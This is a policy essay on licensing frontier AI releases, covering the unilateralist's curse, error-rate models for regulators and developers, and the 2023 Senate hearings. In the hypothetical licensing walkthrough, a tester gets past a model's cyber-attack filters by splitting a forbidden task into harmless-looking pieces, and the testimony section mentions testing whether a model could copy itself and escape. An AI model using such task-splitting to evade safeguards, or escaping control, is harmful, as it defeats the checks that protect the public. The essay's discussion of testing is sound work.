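# Licensing the release of frontier AI models through a single public authority

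## What a release licence is and what it would replace

A release licence is permission that a developer must get from a public authority before it may lawfully release an AI model. Proposals for such licences concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Release can mean selling access to a model that stays on the developer's computers, or publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Governments have long licensed other risky products in this way. An American aircraft maker cannot sell a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design, and a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. No American statute requires similar approval before an AI model is released.

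### Who decides now

In the United States, the company that builds a model decides whether to release it. The leading developers have written their own safety policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that each policy defines capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company is supposed to tighten its security and deployment controls. The company also judges whether it has kept to its policy. According to *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), the thresholds, risk reports, executive review and decision to deploy all remain with the developer. The same paper gives the best reason for this arrangement: developers often know more than their customers about how to test a model and about the early signs of catastrophic risk.

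Federal policy supports this arrangement. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release, as the National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, and they may also decline. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI". The order rules that out: Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes its ban on any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". (The same month nonetheless brought a government hold on two Anthropic models.)

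California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, at home and abroad, that developers should adopt and publish such frameworks. Firmer control over deployment is rare elsewhere too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for "deployment control capacity", a much looser category than licensing.

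### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten friends are planning a surprise party for someone who has been ill, and each wonders privately whether the guest would rather know in advance. Nine decide to keep quiet. The tenth decides that a warning would be kinder and sends a message, so the guest finds out despite the other nine's decision. If twenty friends had been planning the party, such a message would have been more likely, even if each were just as careful and kind.

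Philosophers call this pattern the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can take an action alone, whoever most overrates the action tends to take it, so it happens too often. A simple mathematical model of independent errors gives the same result. Frontier developers are in roughly this position. Several of them hold models of similar ability, and each judges for itself whether release would do more good than harm, so the most optimistic developer's judgement determines whether a model of that ability is released.

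The unilateralist's curse fits model releases imperfectly, because each developer controls only its own model. It applies best to harms that follow once anyone releases a capability, such as expert help with a cyberattack, and less well to a defect found only in one company's product.

The curse is also distinct from competition, since it can arise even when, as with the friends in the example, nobody gains by acting. AI companies do gain a great deal by releasing first. Senator Adam Schiff was referring to this commercial pressure in October 2026 when he spoke of "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to hold, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, adds that developers collect most of the rewards of a release while the public bears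 the risks. A licence could help with all of these problems, since rivals would face the same requirement and the official deciding would have no product to sell. But it would address the curse by replacing many judgements with one, and if that judgement were wrong, no developer's better judgement could correct it.

### The parts of a licence

*Certified Safe* uses the general term "approval regulation" for rules that bar a firm from marketing a product, or in some cases even developing it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the FAA, the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as its models. The idea reached the Senate in 2023, when Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown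 University, lists that regime first among the framework's five pillars. Two statutes could fit this outline and still give the authority very different amounts of power.

A licensing law must define which models need a licence. The simplest test is size, which regulators measure by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Such a rule is easy to apply because developers know the number before training begins, but the number is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. *Certified Safe* lists as an unsolved problem that such a threshold may cover harmless models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,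 told senators in 2023 that capability would be a better test than size. The law firm Pillsbury's summary of the hearing gives as examples the ability to manipulate people and the ability to help create novel biological agents. Under a capability test, however, somebody must examine the model to find out whether the law covers it.

Some proposals would require a licence for the company as well as the model. Under the charter plan described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company would need new approval every ten years to operate, and its high-risk systems would need separate approval before release.

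Licences also differ in what the applicant must show. The FAA asks whether an aircraft is safe to fly, while the FDA asks whether a drug is safe and whether it works. At the 2023 hearing, the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed that developers file a safety case and prove that a model's benefits outweigh its harms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that nuclear power plant operators already have to make one.

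Under a licence, the burden of proof lies with the applicant, which matters most when the evidence is thin. American drug law shows the difference this makes. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without anyone checking whether it was poisonous. The company's laboratory had checked only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. At the time, a company could sell a new drug without proving anything to the government. The following year, Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety first.

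That 1938 law also gave the FDA a review clock, a deadline by which the authority must decide. The agency had 60 days to block an unsafe drug, which Congress raised to 180 in 1962. The effect of a clock depends on the default, the rule for what happens if the authority does nothing. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and that the developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. A developer facing an overworked agency would therefore only have to wait. Under the opposite default, the agency's delay would keep the model off the market without any official having refused it.

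The authority can usually attach conditions to an approval, such as limiting use of the model to vetted customers, rather than simply granting or refusing a licence. *Certified Safe* describes the approval as a "deployment card" that sets out the legal terms of use and instructions for safety measures after release. An applicant who dislikes the outcome can appeal to a court or a higher board. Appeals mostly correct mistaken refusals, because a company knows when it has been refused and can pay lawyers to challenge the decision, while the people whom a bad approval will hurt seldom know it yet.

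Finally, the authority can revoke a licence. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the elixir, and they got back what remained. An authority could similarly recall a model that runs on its developer's servers by ordering the developer to switch it off. Once the weights are public, though, other people hold copies that inspectors can't collect, so a licence to publish weights is in practice permanent.

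### An application from filing to decision

A hypothetical developer called Larkspur applies for a release licence on 1 March. The statute sets a 90-day review, puts the burden of proof on the applicant and bars release by default. Larkspur's model took more computation than the statutory threshold, so the law applies. The safety case makes three claims: the model gives a novice no material help in producing a pathogen, the company's filters stop requests for working cyberattacks, and staff can cut off all access within an hour. Larkspur and the authority agreed on a test for each claim while the model was in training. (*Certified Safe* borrows this step from aircraft certification, but its own scheme starts earlier, with a permit for training.) An official confirms that the file is complete, and the 90-day review begins.

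The authority's testers repeat the experiments and confirm the pathogen results. But on day 40, one tester gets past the cyber filters by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. The authority stops the clock and asks for a remedy. Larkspur spends three weeks rebuilding the filters, the tester tries again and fails to get past them, and the clock restarts.

On day 85 the authority decides. Larkspur may offer the model through its own servers but may not publish the weights, though it can appeal against that ban. It must report serious incidents within 15 days and apply again before making any substantial modification. If the testers had still been at work on day 90, Larkspur would have had to wait for them to finish. If the rules instead allowed release once 90 days had passed without a decision, Larkspur could have released the model that day, even with the hole in the filter.

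### Weaker rules

Several other kinds of rule resemble a licence but leave the release decision with the developer. Registration puts the developer and its model on an official list, and officials cannot refuse a complete entry. A duty of notice goes further by requiring the developer to tell the government or the public what it is about to release. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would impose such a duty. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, due before or at deployment, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill also contains a licence, but for the independent organisations that would verify developers' work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reported on 1 December that Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking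 the text.

Compulsory testing without a veto comes closest to a licence, and readers of a bill can easily mistake it for one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework of this type. Developers would have to submit each model before release to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. CAISI could not block the release, even after a bad result, and the developer could release the model if CAISI did not finish testing in time. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity to test. Such testing is still useful because officials learn what is coming and can warn hospitals or banks.

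Liability applies after someone has been harmed and sues, when a court may order the developer to pay. *Certified Safe* treats existing negligence law as one more cost that a company weighs when assessing risk, and a company may decide to accept that cost. The threat of liability also weakens as the possible harm grows, because a court cannot collect more than the company has.

A power to shut models down lets the government overrule a developer, but only once a model is in use. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or a shutdown after certain incidents. A release licence would move the burden of justification from officials to the developer, who would have to make the case for a model before releasing it.

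One of these rules can also develop into another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sketches such a path for training runs, from advance notice to a compulsory risk assessment and perhaps eventually to approval.

### False approval and false refusal

An authority that decides on releases can make a false approval, which lets out a model whose release does more harm than good, or a false refusal, which blocks or delays a model whose release would have done more good than harm. Both errors are defined by the overall effect of the release, so approving a model that helps a thousand doctors and one swindler may well be right. An authority can make either error even if it follows every procedure carefully.

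A mistaken approval is easier to see than a mistaken refusal. After a mistaken approval there are victims, incident reports and probably a congressional hearing about the licence. Suppose instead that the authority refuses a model that would have found a flaw in hospital software a month before criminals did. The criminals find the flaw, the hospital closes its emergency room, and everyone blames the criminals. Neither the patients nor the official who signed the refusal will connect it with the closure, because nobody sees the benefits that an unreleased model would have had.

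When an authority approves a release, it gets evidence about whether it was right, and it can tighten the conditions or revoke the licence. If it refuses, it loses most of the evidence that could show the refusal was a mistake. Officials who expect to be blamed for visible harm but not for unseen losses also have a personal reason to refuse in doubtful cases, or to ask for one more test.

Some false approvals also stay hidden, because fraudsters do not disclose which model wrote their letters. A refused developer knows how much revenue it has lost and will complain loudly, but that revenue is a poor measure of what the public lost. An authority can recover some of the missing evidence by allowing a small release to selected users, or by watching what happens where a comparable model is already on sale.

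## One regulator's errors compared with those of many developers

A release licence is worth having only if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the mistakes it adds. Two simple models help compare them. One describes the unilateralist's curse, and the other, from economics, describes how an organisation's structure changes the errors it makes.

### The model behind the curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine N agents who all want what is best for everyone and could each undertake the same initiative. Its true value, V*, counts its effects on everyone and is the same whoever acts. Each agent has only an estimate of V*, equal to V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero.

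If V* is negative, nobody should act, but an agent will act if its error pushes its estimate above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is smaller than x. One agent holds back with probability F(−V*), and all N hold back with probability F(−V*)<sup>N</sup>. The probability that somebody acts is therefore 1 − F(−V*)<sup>N</sup>, which approaches 1 as N grows. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, note one exception: if errors have a maximum size and the initiative's harm exceeds it, no agent will act.

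A good initiative fails only if every agent is too pessimistic about it, because it goes ahead if even one agent judges it correctly. Adding agents therefore makes harmful initiatives more likely and rarely prevents a good one.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the danger with Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

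The curse resembles an older idea about auctions, the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the one that most overestimates the oil tends to win and so to pay too much.

### Why a second approval cuts both ways

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging fallible reviewers. In a polyarchy, each reviewer can accept a project alone, and a project that one rejects can go to another. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from a lower bureau and then from an upper one.

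Suppose each of two reviewers independently accepts a particular project with probability p. A polyarchy accepts the project if either reviewer does, with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>. A hierarchy accepts it only if both do, with probability p<sup>2</sup>. The polyarchy's probability is higher for every p between 0 and 1, whether the project is good or bad. Requiring another approval therefore reduces false approvals and increases false refusals, even if all the reviewers are competent.

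A polyarchy accepts a project if either of its two reviewers approves it, while a hierarchy requires both to approve. The two systems therefore differ only over projects on which the reviewers disagree. Which system is better depends on whether those projects would, on average, do more good than harm. That depends on what share of all proposed projects are bad, and on how much harm a bad project does compared with the benefit of a good one.

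Today's developers form a polyarchy, meaning that each can decide on its own to release a model. Under licensing, developers would remain the first reviewers, since a model would still need a developer that wants to release it, but the public authority would also have to approve the release.

### A worked example

Suppose a release has a true value of −1, and each judge's error is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is a fairly hard case, because the harm is about as large as a typical error. A judge will wrongly favour the release only if their error is above +1, which happens with probability 0.159.

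With five developers deciding separately, each holds back with probability 0.841. All five do so with probability 0.841<sup>5</sup>, or 0.422, so at least one releases with probability 0.578. (With four developers the figure is 49.9%, a hair under the 50% that Bostrom and colleagues give for that number.)

With a regulator added, the harmful release goes ahead only if some developer wants it and the regulator also misjudges it. If the regulator's error is independent of the developers' errors, the probability of both is 0.578 × 0.159, or about 0.09.

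The regulator wrongly refuses a good release, with a true value of +1, with probability 0.159. Without a regulator, the public would lose this release only if all five developers misjudged it, which has a probability of 0.159<sup>5</sup>, or about one in ten thousand.

| Who decides | Probability that a harmful release (−1) goes ahead | Probability that a good release (+1) does not |
|---|---|---|
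| One judge alone | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Any of five developers | 0.578 | 0.0001 |
| Any of five developers, then a regulator | 0.092 | 0.159 |

The licence lowers the risk of a false approval by about 0.49 and raises the risk of a false refusal by about 0.16. If half of all proposed releases are harmful, the licence reduces expected harm when a false approval does more than about a third (0.16/0.49) as much harm as a false refusal. If one release in ten is harmful, nine releases could be wrongly refused for every one that could be wrongly approved, so a false approval must do more than about 3 times as much harm as a false refusal. If one in a hundred is harmful, it must do more than about 32 times as much.

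Delay makes these figures worse for the licence. Suppose the loss from delaying a good model for review is a twentieth of the loss from refusing it. The authority then imposes that loss even on the good models it approves, which raises the break-even ratio from 0.33 to 0.41 when half of releases are harmful.

Whether a ratio of 32 is high depends on the harm. A release that might help someone start an epidemic could easily exceed it, while one that might slightly improve spam would not. A licence that covers only models with dangerous capabilities is therefore much more likely to be worthwhile than one that covers every large model, because it concentrates review where harmful releases are more common and mistakes are more serious.

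A historical objection to the whole argument also depends on the share of releases that are harmful. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who acted alone against the prevailing view have often brought progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this concession its main argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so conformist that a bias towards acting alone did them good.

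Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks that existing institutions often manage the problem well enough. Markets even benefit from entrepreneurs who overrate their own ideas, because most failures do little damage. He thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas, and tail risks (very unlikely but very bad disasters), and he expected future AI to combine all three. This seems a fair answer to the historical objection, since a good record with pamphlets and start-ups is weak evidence about a technology whose worst failures could be far larger.

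### Noise and bias

A regulator may have less expertise than the developers, which raises the question of how poor its judgement could get before the licence stopped helping. Poor judgement can mean large random errors (noise) or errors that lean in one direction (bias).

However noisy a lone regulator's estimates become, the probability that it approves the harmful release stays below one half, because an unbiased estimate of a harmful release is always more likely to fall below zero than above it. If the standard deviation doubles to 2, that probability is 0.31. With the same noise, the probability that at least one of five developers releases the model is 0.84. Tail risks tend to produce large errors of this kind because, as Armstrong points out, there is little data about them, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions.

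Bias is more dangerous than random error. A regulator that has grown close to the industry might overrate every release by about the same amount. If that amount is 1.2 standard deviations, its average estimate of the harmful release rises from −1 to +0.2, and it approves the release with probability 0.58. This is about the same as the probability that at least one of the five developers would approve it.

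Even this regulator would stop some harmful releases if the developers kept screening as carefully as before. The probability of a harmful release getting past both would be 0.578 × 0.578, or 0.33. But developers may well screen less once somebody else is checking. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose their own standards, they found that firms in a polyarchy set stricter ones than bureaus in a hierarchy, because a bureau knows that another bureau will check its decisions. Armstrong gives an example in which a researcher is right to relax. The researcher finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects and should pass it on, since later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. That reasoning fails if the later stages do not work, and Armstrong says that companies must take responsibility themselves when they know the regulator is corrupt, mismanaged or captured.

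If developers stopped screening and applied for a licence for every model, the overall error rate would equal the regulator's own. An unbiased regulator would still lower it from 0.578 to 0.159. The biased regulator would not lower it at all, even though the country would have paid for a licensing office.

Regulators can also be biased against approval, and officials who expect blame for visible harm have reason to be. A bias of 1.2 standard deviations would almost eliminate false approvals, but the authority would refuse a good release with probability 0.58. If half of releases are harmful, the licence would then be justified only if a false approval were at least about as bad as a false refusal. If one in a hundred is harmful, a false approval would have to be about 100 times as bad.

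### Many models and shared errors

The figure of 0.09 applies only if the regulator settles a single question once, such as whether the public should have access to a given capability. In practice it would license models one at a time. If five developers each apply to release a different model with a value of −1, and the regulator makes an independent error about each, the probability that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.841<sup>5</sup>, or 0.578 again. (If the developers screen their own models first, the figure is 0.12.) The probability of a mistaken approval also rises if a developer can resubmit a refused model until it gets a lenient reviewer.

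A regulator can limit this by reusing its findings from one application when it assesses similar models, but a mistake in the first decision then affects all the later ones.

The developers' errors may not be independent either. They hire from the same universities, use many of the same tests and read the same research, so if one misses a danger, the others may miss it too. If half the variance of each developer's error comes from sources common to all five, the probability that at least one releases the harmful model falls from 0.578 to about 0.41. If their errors are identical, the five behave like one developer and the probability is 0.159, which leaves much less for a regulator to correct. An independent regulator would lower it to 0.025. When half of releases are harmful, the break-even cost ratio would rise from a third to one.

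If the regulator has the same blind spot as developers, its approval adds no protection against it. Both could make the same errors if they use AI models to assess risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared estimates of that risk from 241 models and found that newer models agree more closely. The standard deviation between models was 5.5 percentage points for those released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for those released from then on. Closer agreement doesn't show that the estimates have become more accurate, and an official who consulted three of these models would not be getting three independent opinions.

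### Evidence that comes from the applicant

A regulator that relies on the applicant's evidence repeats the applicant's errors. The developer that applies is likely to be the one that most overrates its model. If the regulator only reads that developer's test results and reaches the same conclusion, the harmful release goes ahead with probability 0.578, the same as without a licensing requirement. If the regulator runs its own tests on half the applications and accepts the developer's results on the other half, the probability is about 0.34.

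A regulator can approve harmful models even when developers report all their results honestly. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study an applicant who pays for research, publishes all the results and chooses when to stop. Suppose 30 of 100 models are good and 70 are harmful, and the regulator approves any model that is at least as likely to be good as harmful. If testing is free, each developer keeps testing until its model either reaches even odds or is plainly harmful. All 30 good models reach even odds, and so do 30 of the harmful ones, because a group of models with even odds must contain as many harmful models as good ones. The regulator therefore makes 30 false approvals despite reading the evidence correctly. If each harmful model does as much harm as each good model does good, the public is no better off than if all 100 were banned.

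The regulator can prevent this by committing to a stricter standard in advance. When testing costs nothing and delay does no harm, Henry and Ottaviani find that this commitment removes both kinds of error, because the developer has to keep testing until the truth is clear.

Testing costs money and takes time, which largely overturns the ranking. The developer pays for the tests, so a regulator that considers only the public's side of the decision tends to demand too many. Some developers then abandon good models before they can prove their case. If testing is expensive enough, society does better by leaving more of the decision to the developer. This result weighs against a licence that requires years of trials, but it matters less for a test that a few specialists can finish in a fortnight.

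Developers may also know things about their models that they have left out of their applications. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. In the model, the prospect of review deters firms from submitting the worst products, but the regulator often can't tell a product that just meets its standard from one that just misses it. Licensing should therefore stop flagrantly dangerous models more reliably than borderline ones.

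Some of this difficulty depends on how officials write the rule. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) examines regulators who know less than the providers and can test only a limited sample of a system's behaviour. The paper derives conditions under which a rule can exclude every provider that breaks it and admit every one that complies. Where those conditions fail, the regulator can switch to an enforceable measure or adopt a more conservative rule. The paper also warns that a badly chosen measure can give "false legitimacy" to weak standards. A regulator using such a measure could wrongly approve a model that passed every official test.

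Applications do give the regulator one advantage that no developer has, which is access to several companies' evidence. If it could average the independent estimates of all five developers, the standard deviation of its error would fall from 1 to 0.45, and it would misjudge both the harmful and the good release with a probability of only 0.013. Real evidence would never combine so neatly, but much of the case for a central authority may rest on what it can learn by comparing one company's results with another's. (Committees offer another way to cut both errors: a majority vote of five independent judges would bring each down to about 0.03.)

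### Developers that correct themselves

Developers could reduce the curse without a regulator by requiring a higher estimate of a release's value before going ahead. A sensible bidder at an auction reasons the same way. A developer's decision to release a capability makes a difference only if no other developer releases it, so it should ask what the release is probably worth if all the others have considered releasing and decided against it. Their decisions are evidence against releasing, and the evidence is stronger when there are more of them.

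Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an agent's estimate of an initiative's value should be before the agent acts, assuming that good and bad initiatives are equally common and that true values vary about as much as the errors in the estimates. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

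With a bar of 1 in the earlier example, each of the five developers would release the harmful model only if its own estimate had an error above +2. The probability that at least one released it would fall from 0.578 to 0.11, and the probability that all five held back a good release would be 0.03. With the licence in the table, false approvals are slightly less likely, at 0.09, but false refusals are about five times as likely. On these numbers five cautious developers would be better than a licence, because a good model is released if any one of their five estimates is above the bar.

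Sah and Stiglitz reached a similar result in one version of their model. With fixed standards, a hierarchy becomes more attractive as the share of bad projects grows. But when reviewers could choose their standards, a polyarchy did better whenever bad projects outnumbered good ones. Errors in that version have a maximum size, so each reviewer can set a standard that no bad project will meet, and a second reviewer then adds only good projects. No such standard exists when errors follow a normal distribution, so applying the result to AI requires caution.

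Getting developers to behave this way is difficult because each must know roughly how many rivals it has and trust them to be equally cautious. If four of the five use a bar of 1 and the fifth still releases on any estimate above zero, the probability of a harmful release rises from 0.11 to 0.23.

People also correct too little in experiments. In 1994 the economists Charles Holt and Roger Sherman published results from a bidding game in which buyers made offers to a seller who knew what the item was worth. If the seller accepts an offer, the item is probably worth less than the buyer hoped, so buyers should bid lower. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares the results with several theoretical predictions. The predicted average bid was about 3.00 with full correction and 3.56 with none, but the actual average was 3.78. In a version of the game that required no such correction, bids averaged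 2.03 against a prediction of about 2.00, so the buyers were not simply reckless. An AI company with a risk team might do better than these buyers, but it would also be under commercial pressure to release.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, where a catastrophe would hurt both. If a developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a worse possible catastrophe makes it more willing to deploy early, to get there first. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, although the cause is rivalry, not noisy estimates. It compares the race with the choice of a single planner who considers the harm to both developers. A regulator could also consider both, whereas a developer that adopts a stricter release standard alone may lose the race.

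### Vetoes and borders

When any one of several actors can block an initiative, the most pessimistic of them decides, and good initiatives fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. The same calculation applies to wrongful refusals. If a good release needed the approval of five independent offices, at least one would wrongly refuse it with probability 0.578.

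A single regulator can already block a release, and each additional office with a veto makes it more likely that a good release is refused. If a security agency and a technology agency must both approve, the probability that a good release is refused rises from 0.159 to 0.29, while the probability that both approve a harmful one drops to 0.025. Legislators who add a second agency to reassure worried colleagues make this tradeoff whether or not they intend to.

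The default also matters here. Suppose a model may go on sale unless officials object. If either of two offices can block it, the effect is the same as requiring approval from both. If both must object to block it, the effect is the same as letting either one approve, and a harmful release gets through with probability 0.29. Sah and Stiglitz proved this equivalence in general. Readers can therefore learn very little from a bill's promise of "review by two agencies" until they know the default.

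A national licence removes the unilateralist's curse only inside one country. If five countries each have a regulator and a developer that wants to release a similar model, the regulators are in the same position the developers were in before licensing. The probability that at least one of them will approve the harmful release is 0.578. If the model's weights are published, one approval is enough, since anyone in the other four countries can download them. Bostrom and colleagues foresaw that relying on national laws "would merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations".

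Countries can respond in the same ways as developers, by pooling evidence, raising their standards or agreeing to decide together. Armstrong thinks international negotiation often works, and compares it to the slow bargaining over pollution, which goes on until the powerful countries at least grudgingly accept the result. A vote among the countries able to act would be quicker. But a country might take part while intending to go ahead whatever the result, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest the others may have good reason to exclude it from the vote.

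## The 2023 Senate hearings and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, how Congress should regulate AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and spoken by a software clone of his voice. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) contains the witnesses' testimony.

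### Three proposals

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Altman proposed a government agency that would license AI work above "a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw a licence. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Outside experts would audit the results, so the public wouldn't have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

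Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was softer and less clear than his spoken testimony. It called for "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities, together with incentives to comply. Officials cannot refuse a complete registration, so this wording left open whether the government could stop a release. At the hearing, when Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence, Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for the same thing.

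Marcus proposed a safety review like the FDA's before a model reached the public on a large scale, and a second body to monitor models after release and recall them if necessary. He was most worried about products that reach 100 million people without outside review. He said a developer might reasonably release a model to one million or ten million people, because problems would then come to light while they were still small.

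Marcus had two recent products in mind. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had advised a journalist to get a divorce, and Microsoft kept it on the market, though he would have withdrawn it temporarily. OpenAI had released plug-ins for ChatGPT, and within weeks other people had built AutoGPT, a program that gave a model access to the internet and to source code. A reviewer who tested only the plug-ins would have had to guess what other people would build with them, which is a good reason to want monitoring as well as review.

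Montgomery thought the government should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Her "precision regulation" would put the strictest rules on the most dangerous uses, as the European Union was then planning to do, and existing agencies would enforce much of it. She said she didn't think the country needed a new agency, although she allowed that some AI tools might need a licence. When Senator Cory Booker questioned her later, she agreed that she could imagine a specialised agency.

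Senator Mazie Hirono saw that regulating AI by use is difficult because the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. Rules about use work well for a bank that uses AI to grant loans, because the bank is easy to find and already has a regulator, but not for someone who wants help making a pathogen and won't tell any regulator their purpose. If the developer releases the model openly, the last practical chance to prevent such a use may be before the release.

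### The senators' doubts

Hawley distrusted agencies because, he said, the interests they are supposed to watch usually end up controlling them. The FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX had recently given some support to that complaint. He preferred to let injured people sue AI companies. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits available but pointed out that they can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, such as for mass-produced misinformation.

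Blumenthal was concerned that a new regulator would lack expertise. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientists "you guys will run circles around 'em". A regulator without that funding and expertise would have to accept the applicant's own test results, including any errors.

Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough for everything AI might do, and noted that a rule requiring labels on generated images would not need one. Altman largely agreed. He thought current models did not justify a new licensing agency, but wanted licences for the much more powerful systems he expected on the way to artificial general intelligence.

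Senator Peter Welch, who favoured an agency, asked what could go wrong with one. Altman feared that an agency would slow American companies while China or another country moved ahead, or burden small companies and open-source developers with rules that only a large company could afford. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which the government appears to act but only keeps small competitors out. Montgomery worried that companies would escape responsibility for harms they were already causing.

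### The framework of September 2023

Four months later, Blumenthal and Hawley set out their plan in a two-page framework for a future AI act, which Blumenthal's office published. It combined Blumenthal's interest in an agency with Hawley's interest in lawsuits.

The licensing clause covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as the example, and companies whose models are used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. GPT-4 was already on sale, so the senators wanted licensing to cover less advanced models than those Altman had described to Hirono. Far more companies would have to apply for a licence than if the clause covered only frontier models.

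These companies would have to register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents. These conditions concern how a company is run and do not require any particular test result. A developer with an excellent testing programme could therefore learn from it that a new model helps novices make pathogens and still meet the conditions as written.

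In this respect it falls short of approval regulation, under which the licence depends on the experimental results. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that even approval regulation would suit frontier AI if Congress applied it simplistically.

The clause also leaves unclear whether the licence applies to the company or to each model. If it applies to the company, every licensed developer would still decide for itself which models to release, so the unilateralist's curse would remain.

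The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses", a phrase that does not obviously cover a company that already has one. It would cooperate with other enforcers, perhaps including state attorneys general with parallel powers. These enforcers could punish violations, but the framework gives them no say over license applications, so they would add no vetoes to the licensing process. The oversight body would also report on technical developments and economic effects such as job losses.

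The authority's staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, meant to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door", the movement of officials between an agency and the companies it regulates. The framework does not describe those rules. Strict rules could make it harder to find expert staff, the other problem Blumenthal raised, because many of the people best able to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Congress would have to pay well to attract them to a job that might restrict what work they could do next.

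Under the framework's other provisions:

- People could sue AI companies for harm, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI.
- Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries.
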